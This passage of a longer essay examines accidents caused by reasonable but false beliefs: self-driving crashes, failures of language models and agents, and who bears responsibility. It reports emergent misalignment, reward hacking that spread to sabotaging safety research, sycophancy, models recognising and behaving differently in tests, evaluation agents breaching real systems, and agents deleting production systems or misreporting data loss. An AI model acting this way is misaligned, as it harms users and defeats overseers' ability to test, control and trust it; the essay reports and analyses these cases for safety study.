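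In most of these cases, the developers knew about the general hazard and relied on a safeguard to control it. Uber relied on an operator, Cruise on having the car pull over, and Waymo on remote staff or a software update. The least justified assumptions were often about these safeguards rather than the world outside the car. But a few well-known cases can't show how many crashes overall result from assumptions that were reasonable but wrong.

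### How often do such surprises happen?

A self-driving system can have a good crash record and still rely on an assumption that later proves fatal. According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents between September 2016 and the death in Tempe. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Uber's car hit something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car. Engineers could not have learned from any of these collisions how the software would respond to a woman pushing a bicycle.

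Waymo has published much better evidence about overall safety. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study, its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The company later reported 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. Waymo has an obvious interest in these results. Outsiders can check many of its crashes against reports to the federal government, but the estimates for human drivers are harder to check because people do not report every crash.

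If the figures are roughly right, strange new failures do not make Waymo's cars more dangerous overall than human drivers. The crash totals include surprising failures as well as ordinary ones, and the cars apparently avoid far more crashes caused by speeding, drink or tiredness than they add. This result does not carry over to other companies' cars. It also does not show how many of Waymo's crashes involved a false assumption, because crash statistics do not record what engineers had reason to believe.

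The figures are weaker evidence about very rare events, such as deaths. American drivers cause roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 238 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. Its software and the roads would also have to stay much the same over that distance.

Rare failures also become regular as a fleet grows. Cruise estimated that a serious crash of this kind would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 2 million miles a week would have one every 5 to 50 weeks. Crash rates also leave out most of what happened in the power cut, because a stationary taxi can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

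## Failures of language models and AI agents that surprised their makers

The developers of a self-driving car can list most of the hazards on a road. Nobody can do that for a language model, because people ask it about everything from tax law to their marriages, and some companies let it operate software with little supervision. Its developers therefore rely heavily on general beliefs about training and testing. In 2025 and 2026, four of these beliefs proved false or much less reliable than developers had assumed:

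- Narrow training has narrow effects.
- The standard checks cover what matters.
- A test shows how a model behaves in use.
- Agents under test cannot reach the outside world.

The first belief had the best grounds, but it failed in a laboratory experiment that hurt nobody.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on examples of one task. They had reason from experience to expect the effects to stay within that task, since a model trained to write better code did not usually start giving malicious advice about marriage. The one exception researchers knew of was that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, sometimes without the developers intending it.

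In early 2025, researchers at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, and several other institutions found that training a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned. The Truthful AI team had set out to test how well models understand their own workings (Quanta Magazine, 2025). *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and adds new ones.

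Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. As intended, the model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80 per cent of new coding requests. But when the researchers asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was tired of their husband to have him killed. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

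They then changed the training data to find out what had caused it:

| Training data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with no warning | About 20 per cent misaligned |
| Secure code | No similar misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class | No similar misalignment |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No similar misalignment, though the model complied with more harmful requests |

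The comparison with the class is the most informative, because only the request differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. In the published *Peer Review File*, a referee for *Nature* offered a simpler explanation, that the harmless request may just have given the model a strong cue to behave normally.

The effect also appeared without code when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences, many of which contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The model was especially likely to give misaligned answers when a question had the same format as the training data. When fine-tuned on insecure code, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o, at a rate of about 50 per cent.

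These rates are a poor guide to how often such a model would harm an ordinary user. Betley and colleagues had selected the eight questions, and the referee noted that on a larger set chosen in advance, the rate was about 3 per cent or less for every model except GPT-4o. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that any such rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. The contrast with the control models is much stronger evidence than any single percentage.

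#### Whether anyone expected it

When the result appeared, some people on social media said they would have predicted it. The commentary *On Emergent Misalignment* replies that most of them were misremembering what they had thought. A small survey offers some support for this. Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that before publishing, his team asked people to predict the outcome without revealing that they already had it. The respondents did not expect it, and Evans knew of no theory that had predicted it. The survey was too small to show what the whole field believed, but it avoided hindsight bias because respondents did not know the result.

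A surprising result can soon seem obvious, as the referees' reports show. One referee called the result "very surprising" and recommended publication. Another called it "an unexpected generalisation effect" in the first round, but argued in the second that it was not surprising. This referee cited a 2024 finding that a single pattern of internal activity largely controls whether a model refuses a request, so narrow training might switch off refusals everywhere.

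That finding explains a different effect. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and the models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious. Someone who knew about the refusal pattern in 2024 could have predicted that a model would refuse less often, but would have had little reason to predict that it would praise Nazis.

#### Explanations found since

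Evans's explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character of the assistant that the model plays. The human writing in the model's original training data probably contains very few characters who secretly sabotage other people's code but are otherwise honest and kind. It may therefore be easier for training to make the whole assistant malicious than to produce this mixture. Evans accepts that this explanation is incomplete, because neural networks can also learn very specific habits. Betley and colleagues cite supporting work in which researchers found that internal features associated with a "toxic persona" became stronger after training on insecure code.

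Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model adopts a new character. Using models' internal representations of prompts before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave more malicious answers to the nearer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The researchers found no such pattern when they simply instructed a model to be evil.

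The format of the data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. These changes and a similar one to a third dataset cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent.

This is the best evidence so far on where the misalignment will appear, but it does not fully explain why the model becomes malicious. In the original experiment, the secure-code examples answered much the same requests as the insecure ones, so their distances from the test prompts would have been about the same. Yet they produced no similar misalignment. Something about the answers seems to determine which behaviour spreads, and distance how far it spreads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment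 scores afterwards.

The effect may also be more fragile than it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that appeared to recover after training on only a few good examples. Most of this quick recovery depended on the length of the answers in the training data.

#### How close it comes to the definition

Before 2025, researchers had reasonable grounds to believe that narrow training could not make a model broadly malicious, but the belief was false. The experiment that disproved it took few resources, but a developer who had trained a model to write code had no obvious reason to ask it about ruling the world. Emergent misalignment therefore meets every condition for an epistemic accident except that no accident occurred. If a company had released such a model in 2024 after fine-tuning it in good faith on faulty code, and the model had talked a user into harming someone,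 there would have been a strong case for calling it an epistemic accident.

According to Evans, researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect under conditions much closer to their normal training. They let one of the company's Claude models learn to cheat on some coding tasks, and it developed unrelated bad behaviour, including attempts to sabotage safety research. Evans also describes models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff could measure dangerous abilities. These models became somewhat malicious themselves. Anthropic used them only internally, but the case shows that the effect can arise by accident at an AI company.

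### An update that passed its checks

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, realised by 27 April that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

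The assumption behind the release was that the company's standard checks covered what mattered. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what these checks were and what they found:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
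| A specific test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

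Every copy of the updated model had the same tendency, and repeating the training would probably have produced it again. The failure was therefore not a coincidence, although it may sound like one of Perrow's normal accidents because several harmless-looking changes combined to cause it.

The user trial was a poor check on the thumbs-up reward because it also measured thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the model. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on these measures.

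This kind of trial can also miss rare harm. Suppose the update encouraged one user in 10,000 to make a disastrous decision. A trial with 100,000 users would include about ten such people, and some of them might have given the model a thumbs-up. A user base of 500 million would include about 50,000.

OpenAI had good reason to think people would like the update, but much weaker reason to think its checks would catch sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, its rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and outside researchers had published work on it. OpenAI could easily have designed a test, for example by asking the model the same question twice with the user expressing opposite opinions.

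The testers' doubts are harder to judge, because they complained mainly about the model's tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI also does not say how often testers felt that earlier updates were slightly off, so these may have been common complaints that look like a clear warning only in hindsight. Even without the testers' remarks, this was a failure of foresight, because OpenAI knew about the hazard and had the means to test for it. OpenAI largely agrees. It calls the launch "the wrong call" and promises to test for sycophancy before future releases.

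### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can distinguish a test from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. If such a model behaves better when tested, it is wrong to assume that the test shows how it behaves in use. Engineers who test an aircraft fuselage don't have this problem. If the fuselage survives 150,000 pressure cycles in a laboratory, they may have left out salt air or bad glue, but they don't have to wonder whether the metal held up better because it was being tested.

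A language model can learn to recognise a test and behave differently during it, without any developer intending this. Volkswagen's engineers produced similar behaviour deliberately. In 2015, American regulators revealed that the company had fitted cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted.

#### How often models notice

In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave an early sign that language models can notice when they are being tested. Asked to find a sentence hidden in a long text, it remarked that someone might have put the sentence there as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews later findings. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs in one group of tests. Anthropic reported that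 such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In 2025, Apollo and OpenAI studied an experimental OpenAI model during reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for successful answers. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the model showed awareness of being tested 20.6 per cent of the time. The summary of his talk gives a figure of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Li and colleagues cite one-third for the same model. The two Claude figures presumably come from different tests, so comparisons between models are reliable only when the tests are the same.

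*EvalDetectBench*, published in September 2026, compares more carefully how well models can tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models to classify each one. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. Within each company's model family, the newest model did best.

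Some of this success may have come from superficial differences. About 76 per cent of the test records were chats rather than coding sessions, compared with 56 per cent of the real ones. A program that called every chat a test would score about 0.60, well below the models' scores, so the mix of records cannot explain most of the result. Li and colleagues also found that 11.25 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings of real records depended on which model had written the record, and they partly corrected for this.

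However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise. Counting how often models mention tests does not settle this, because they may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with public parameters. In every model, an internal pattern separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The strength of the pattern barely correlated with what the model wrote. The pattern may partly reflect differences in style between the prompts, but the result is still a good reason not to conclude that a model has failed to recognise a test just because it doesn't mention one.

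In early 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable, according to an Anthropic report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. That model mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed tests less often or just mentioned them less often.

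#### Whether noticing changes behaviour

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more harmful requests and got better safety scores. But a blatantly harmful request may both look like a test and be easy to refuse, so this association does not prove that awareness caused the refusals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which mentioning a test had little effect on behaviour.

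Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are more convincing. Hobbhahn reports that models acted covertly more often when researchers removed signs of this awareness from the models' reasoning, and less often when researchers added such signs. Other teams altered internal patterns linked to this awareness, which changed how often models complied with harmful requests. These experiments show that awareness can affect behaviour, but not how much it has distorted any particular company's safety tests.

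A model can also look worse in a safety test than in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study models that reason about how people will score or monitor them in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In OpenAI's account of this research, a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones. By the end of one model's training, its reasoning had become so convoluted that the researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. The post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* takes a more sceptical view of the published transcripts, and the researchers say that reasoning about scoring or monitoring is not harmful in itself.

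More testing may not help if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real cases, recognises 80 per cent of test cases as tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.2 × 2 per cent, or 0.4 per cent. A million more tests of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. If the developers make the tests more realistic, so that the model recognises only 40 per cent of them, the measured rate will rise to 1.2 per cent, although the model has not changed.

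Until about 2023, developers could reasonably assume that models would not behave differently when tested, because models showed little sign of recognising tests. But researchers had discussed since at least 2019 that a system might behave well only when observed, and by 2025 companies were publishing measurements of their own models' awareness of being tested. No one appears to have traced a serious accident to this assumption. If such an accident happens now, the developer will find it hard to argue that nobody had reason to doubt the tests.

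### Agents that reached real systems

To test whether AI agents can break into computers, companies let them attack practice targets and assume that the agents cannot reach anything else. In July 2026, this assumption proved false at OpenAI, and Anthropic disclosed that it had also proved false in its own tests.

Between 11 and 13 July, somebody attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages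 and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them.

OpenAI had therefore been wrong in two ways, because the agents could reach both an outside company and each other. It later paused some of its training for two weeks.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that staff had misconfigured. The problem dated back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

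Anthropic's case resembles the panel that blew out of the Alaska Airlines 737. Anthropic's staff believed that the evaluations were closed off, and the factory's workers believed that the bolts were in place, but neither group had checked reliably enough. Wrong settings are among the most familiar faults in computing, and engineers can test whether a practice environment is closed off before they put an agent in it, so this was not an epistemic accident.

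The grounds for OpenAI's belief are less clear. Its engineers may not have expected hundreds of agents to cooperate, since few people had experience with so many capable agents at once. But the evaluation was meant to measure how well the agents could attack computers, so the company had an obvious reason to expect them to test the barriers around them. OpenAI needs to show that it had checked those barriers against agents this capable.

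On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run again got past a restriction on outside access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The weakness may have been a different one, but after July OpenAI could no longer assume that its restrictions worked.

### Will future failures look like industrial accidents?

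Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Hot Mess of AI* that failures of advanced AI may more often resemble industrial accidents, in which a system does something harmful that serves no stable goal, than the consistent pursuit of a goal its developers did not intend. The latter is a common worry about very capable systems.

They test this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

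Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but its average answer is right, so all its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

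Hägele and colleagues gave models science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually running each one at least 30 times. They used versions of the formula suited to multiple-choice answers and software tests. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

The clearest result is that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the difficulty of the question can't be the only explanation. But a model may reason longer when it is confused, so the length may not be the cause.

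The effect of model size was less consistent. On easy questions, the larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent than those of the smaller models. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

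Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model's error consists of 60 units of bias squared and 40 of variance, and a large model's consists of 4 and 6. Incoherence is 40 per cent for the small model and 60 per cent for the large one, although the large model has far less bias and variance. The comparison with industrial accidents is about which kind of failure will remain, not whether failures will become more common.

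Whether an error comes from bias or variance also affects whether the failure it causes could be an epistemic accident. If developers have measured how often a model makes random errors, an accident caused by such an error is bad luck, like the failure of a pump whose failure rate the airline knows. If they have wrongly assumed that the model is reliable on long tasks, the same error may expose a false belief. Bias is more like a design flaw, because the model will repeat the mistake whenever the same situation arises.

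Bias and variance also need different remedies. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. With the large model's figures, averaging six answers would cut the variance from 6 units to 1 but leave the 4 units of bias. Agents can seldom use this remedy, because they cannot average actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

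The prediction's main weakness is that most of the tasks had a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues believe that what developers rewarded in these tasks differed little from what the developers wanted. Where the two do differ, the researchers expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. An agent can also pursue one goal by different means on each attempt, so varied actions do not prove that it has no stable goal.

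The Hugging Face attack does not fit well with the prediction that failures will be random. About 700 agents joined it, apparently to find out how the evaluation would score them. They were exchanging messages, so they do not count as 700 independent attempts, but their behaviour still looks more like the consistent pursuit of a badly chosen target than like random error.

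## Finding the cause and assigning responsibility

After an attack such as the one on Hugging Face, investigators must find out which assumption failed, and others must decide who should be held responsible. Engineers may fully explain a crash but disagree about whose fault it was, and an insurer may pay for one that nobody can explain.

### Faults without a broken part

When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, a programmer can usually trace the calculation to the faulty line. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains why this does not work for neural networks, the learned models behind most current AI. Engineers could read and correct the rules in older programs called expert systems, but a neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so they have to infer this from its behaviour. Researchers have since linked some patterns of internal activity to particular behaviours,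 but they still cannot list everything a network has learned.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vision model that gives an object in one video frame an 83 per cent chance of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, the model gives the same object a 26 per cent chance of being a human and a 67 per cent chance of being a road sign. Even if investigators found every parameter that contributed to the change, they would not know why training had produced those values.

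Faults are even harder to trace if a model keeps learning after it is sold. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, point out that each copy will develop differently and engineers will struggle to tell a design mistake from something a copy learned later. This matters less for most language models, whose parameters stay fixed between releases. But some agents keep notes from earlier jobs, so investigators may need both the notes and the model to reproduce a failure.

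Investigators can also look for causes by changing one thing and checking whether the failure goes away. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers kept the insecure code but changed the request, and the model no longer became broadly malicious. They learned something about the cause without tracing it to particular parameters.

But such experiments can mislead. Suppose two collections of photographs are each enough to teach a skin-cancer model to rely on doctors' ink markings. If investigators remove either collection and retrain the model, it still fails, so neither collection seems to be the cause. The failure goes away only when they remove both. With ten suspect collections, there are 1,024 combinations to try, and each may need several runs because training is partly random. That many runs would be too expensive for a large language model.

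The model may also be only one of several causes. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025. Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in one of the company's cloud services, and it deleted the live system to rebuild it. It could do so because an engineer's permissions were too broad and because Amazon's rule that two people must approve a change did not cover agents. Any one of narrower permissions, a wider rule or a better choice by the agent would probably have prevented the outage. Calling one of the three failures the root cause is therefore partly a judgement about what should have been different.

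Investigators cannot rely on an agent's own explanation of a failure. In 2025, an agent from the software company Replit wiped a user's database and told him that he could not restore it, but he recovered the data himself. Medsker and Virmani say that the agent lied, though it may have been mistaken. Either way, investigators need a log of the agent's commands, recorded as it runs them.

### The Waterfall train crash

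On 31 January 2003, a commuter train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned on a curve near Waterfall station, killing the driver and six of the 47 passengers. Peter McInerney, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the driver's heart had stopped beating properly, as Hocking (2006) reports in *The Inquiry into the Waterfall train crash*. The controls stayed at full power, and the train reached about 117 km/h on a curve where it would overturn at about 110 km/h.

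The train had a "deadman" system for this emergency. The driver had to hold either a foot pedal or a twisted handle in position, and if he let go of both, the brakes came on. Investigators tested the parts after the crash and found that they worked. The problem was the driver's weight, according to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, which the government released alongside McInerney's report. Pressing the pedal into position took a force equal to the weight of about 9 or 10 kg, but roughly half that was enough to hold it there. Police volunteers of the driver's build pretended to be unconscious in a simulator. The tests showed that the limp legs of someone over 110 kg could hold the pedal down, and the driver weighed about 118 kg.

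In *Blaming Deadmen*, published in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, Kenny (2014) uses the crash to criticise public inquiries. She argues that they usually blame a technical malfunction, an organisational failure or both. Following Downer, she adds a third kind of cause, a failure of knowledge, and says inquiries that overlook it learn less from accidents.

Her categories suit the deadman pedal well. Nothing in it had malfunctioned. Every 90 days an engineer checked that pressing the pedal turned on a light, but this could not show whether an unconscious driver would release it. The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had also based other precautions, including its medical rules for drivers, on the assumption that the deadman system was infallible. An inquiry that only listed management failings might have missed this false belief. Rail Express' *NSW State Rail failed to manage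 safety* (2004) summarised McInerney's interim report as a series of such failings.

But people at the authority had good reason to doubt the pedal. In November 1988, the year the trains entered service, an instructor wrote to the project manager that the weight of his legs could hold it down. The manufacturer could not reproduce the problem at first, but in March 1991 it conceded that the legs of a driver heavier than 115 kg could in theory hold the pedal down. Letters and papers about the system's weaknesses accumulated over the next 12 years, and the Ministry's investigators found no evidence that anyone who knew of them had assessed the risk adequately. Drivers also knew the pedal could be defeated, and some wedged it in place with a flagstick. Investigators found marks consistent with this in all 29 carriages they sampled.

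The false belief that the system was infallible was therefore not well founded, so the crash was a failure of foresight rather than an epistemic accident. Kenny is right that investigators should look for false beliefs as well as broken parts and bad managers. However, the Ministry's investigators identified this assumption while using Reason's model, so an organisational analysis can find such beliefs too.

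The crash had no single root cause either. The authority's medical checks had failed to detect the driver's illness. Nobody had trained the guard to recognise a speeding train and stop it. Some other trains had a vigilance system, which brakes unless the driver keeps responding. A study for McInerney's inquiry found that such a system would have prevented the crash. Each explanation would make different people responsible. Lawyers for the manufacturer argued that any foot pedal would have limitations and that the authority had not asked for one without them.

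### The responsibility gap

At Waterfall there were plenty of people to hold responsible. Matthias argued in 2004 that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody. His argument has six steps:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
3. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, and gives the operator control by explaining this in a manual.
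4. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do.
5. Neither of them therefore has enough control over it.
6. So when the machine does harm, it may be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He illustrates the third step with a candle, which everyone knows how to use without a manual. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. He illustrates the fourth with a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted this delay.

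Porter and colleagues divide the missing control into two kinds. Causal control is control over what a system can do, such as whether a car can overtake. Epistemic control is understanding how the system will use that ability. They think learning weakens both, especially epistemic control. They also note two older difficulties that affect all modern technology: many people contribute to a design, and the harm may occur years later and far away.

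The argument's weak point is the word "enough". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and points out that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. A restaurant owner also lacks complete control over her cooks, but she is still responsible for hiring them carefully and keeping the kitchen clean. Similarly, several people with partial control over an agent can each be partly responsible.

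Porter and colleagues accept that people who did not know their actions would do harm still deserve blame if they did not take enough care to find out. The second step of the argument should therefore cover what people could reasonably have found out as well as what they knew. With that correction, the argument no longer implies that a developer who skipped an obvious test is blameless.

In an epistemic accident, the people involved had good grounds for a false belief, which excuses them from blame. This can leave a responsibility gap even when the machine does not learn. If Boeing's belief about the tear straps had remained well founded until 1988 and nobody had neglected the maintenance, there might have been nobody to blame for Flight 243. Learning machines make these gaps more common only if they cause more accidents that careful people could not have foreseen.

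#### Choosing to release an unpredictable machine

Critics can object that the developer of an unpredictable machine at least knows that it is unpredictable. A man who lets a strange dog off its lead in a playground can't defend himself by saying he had no idea how it would behave. Releasing a model is a human choice made with some knowledge of the risk, and the developer can be responsible for that choice even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm. Medsker and Virmani similarly say that a human authorised the deployment behind every "autonomous" failure.

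Matthias partly accepts this. In a footnote, he says that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it if the manual did not warn of the dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. He gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. If the model misses fewer cancers than the local doctors would, using it may be right even though nobody can predict its mistakes.

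The objection therefore shows that somebody must answer for the decision, but not that this person always deserves blame. A developer has a good answer if she can show that she tested the system, limited its use, warned people about it and had good reason to expect it to do more good than harm. If she can show all this and someone is still hurt, Matthias is right that there may be nobody to blame.

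*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem. Matthias's own paper gives an example of a harmless gap involving a machine that does not learn. If a technician steers a remote-controlled Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, people blame nobody and share the cost. A gap is harder to accept when a stranger is hurt and a company has made money from the risk, but the stranger mainly needs compensation, which does not depend on finding someone to blame.

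### Blaming the nearest person

People often blame the person closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the control-room staff at Three Mile Island.

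The prosecution after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe partly fits her description. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The following year, prosecutors in another county charged the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No court tried the engineers who wrote the braking rules or the managers who removed the second operator.

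However, Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. She could brake and steer, and her job was to watch the road. Investigators found that she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, although she disputed that she was watching it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's poor oversight of its operators. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but she was the only person to face criminal charges for a failure that her employer had helped to cause.

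Medsker and Virmani suggest that meaningful oversight requires a supervisor to have information about what the machine is about to do and why, time to consider that information, and the power to stop the machine. Vasquez could stop the car, but it did not alert her to the emergency until it was almost too late. They argue that the engineer in the Kiro outage had no way to interrupt the agent. Amazon nevertheless attributed the outage to "user error" because the engineer's permissions were too broad. The broad permissions were one of the causes, but they do not explain why an agent assigned to fix a defect deleted the whole system.

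Companies can also act to avoid accountability before an accident happens. *No One to Blame* (2026), an interview study, describes how they use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to shift it to other companies, users or the AI system.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 69 of 190 mock jurors (36.3 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one scenario. In a later phase of the experiment, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. If this happens in real trials, injured people may receive less, because many courts reduce damages in proportion to the victim's share of the fault.

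In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer about equally harshly whether it had ignored the results of safety evaluations for profit or never run them. This suggests that people may not accept ignorance as an excuse when the developer chose not to run the evaluations. But the AI also had different amounts of freedom in the two scenarios, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's behaviour.

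### How courts treat what nobody knew

Porter and colleagues note that a person can owe compensation under civil law without being morally at fault. Burton and colleagues therefore separate the responsibility gap from a liability gap, in which injured people bear the cost themselves. Courts have two main ways of deciding who pays.

In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm of a reasonably foreseeable kind. The standard is what a careful person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, not what the defendant knew. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal applied negligence law after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care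 to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.

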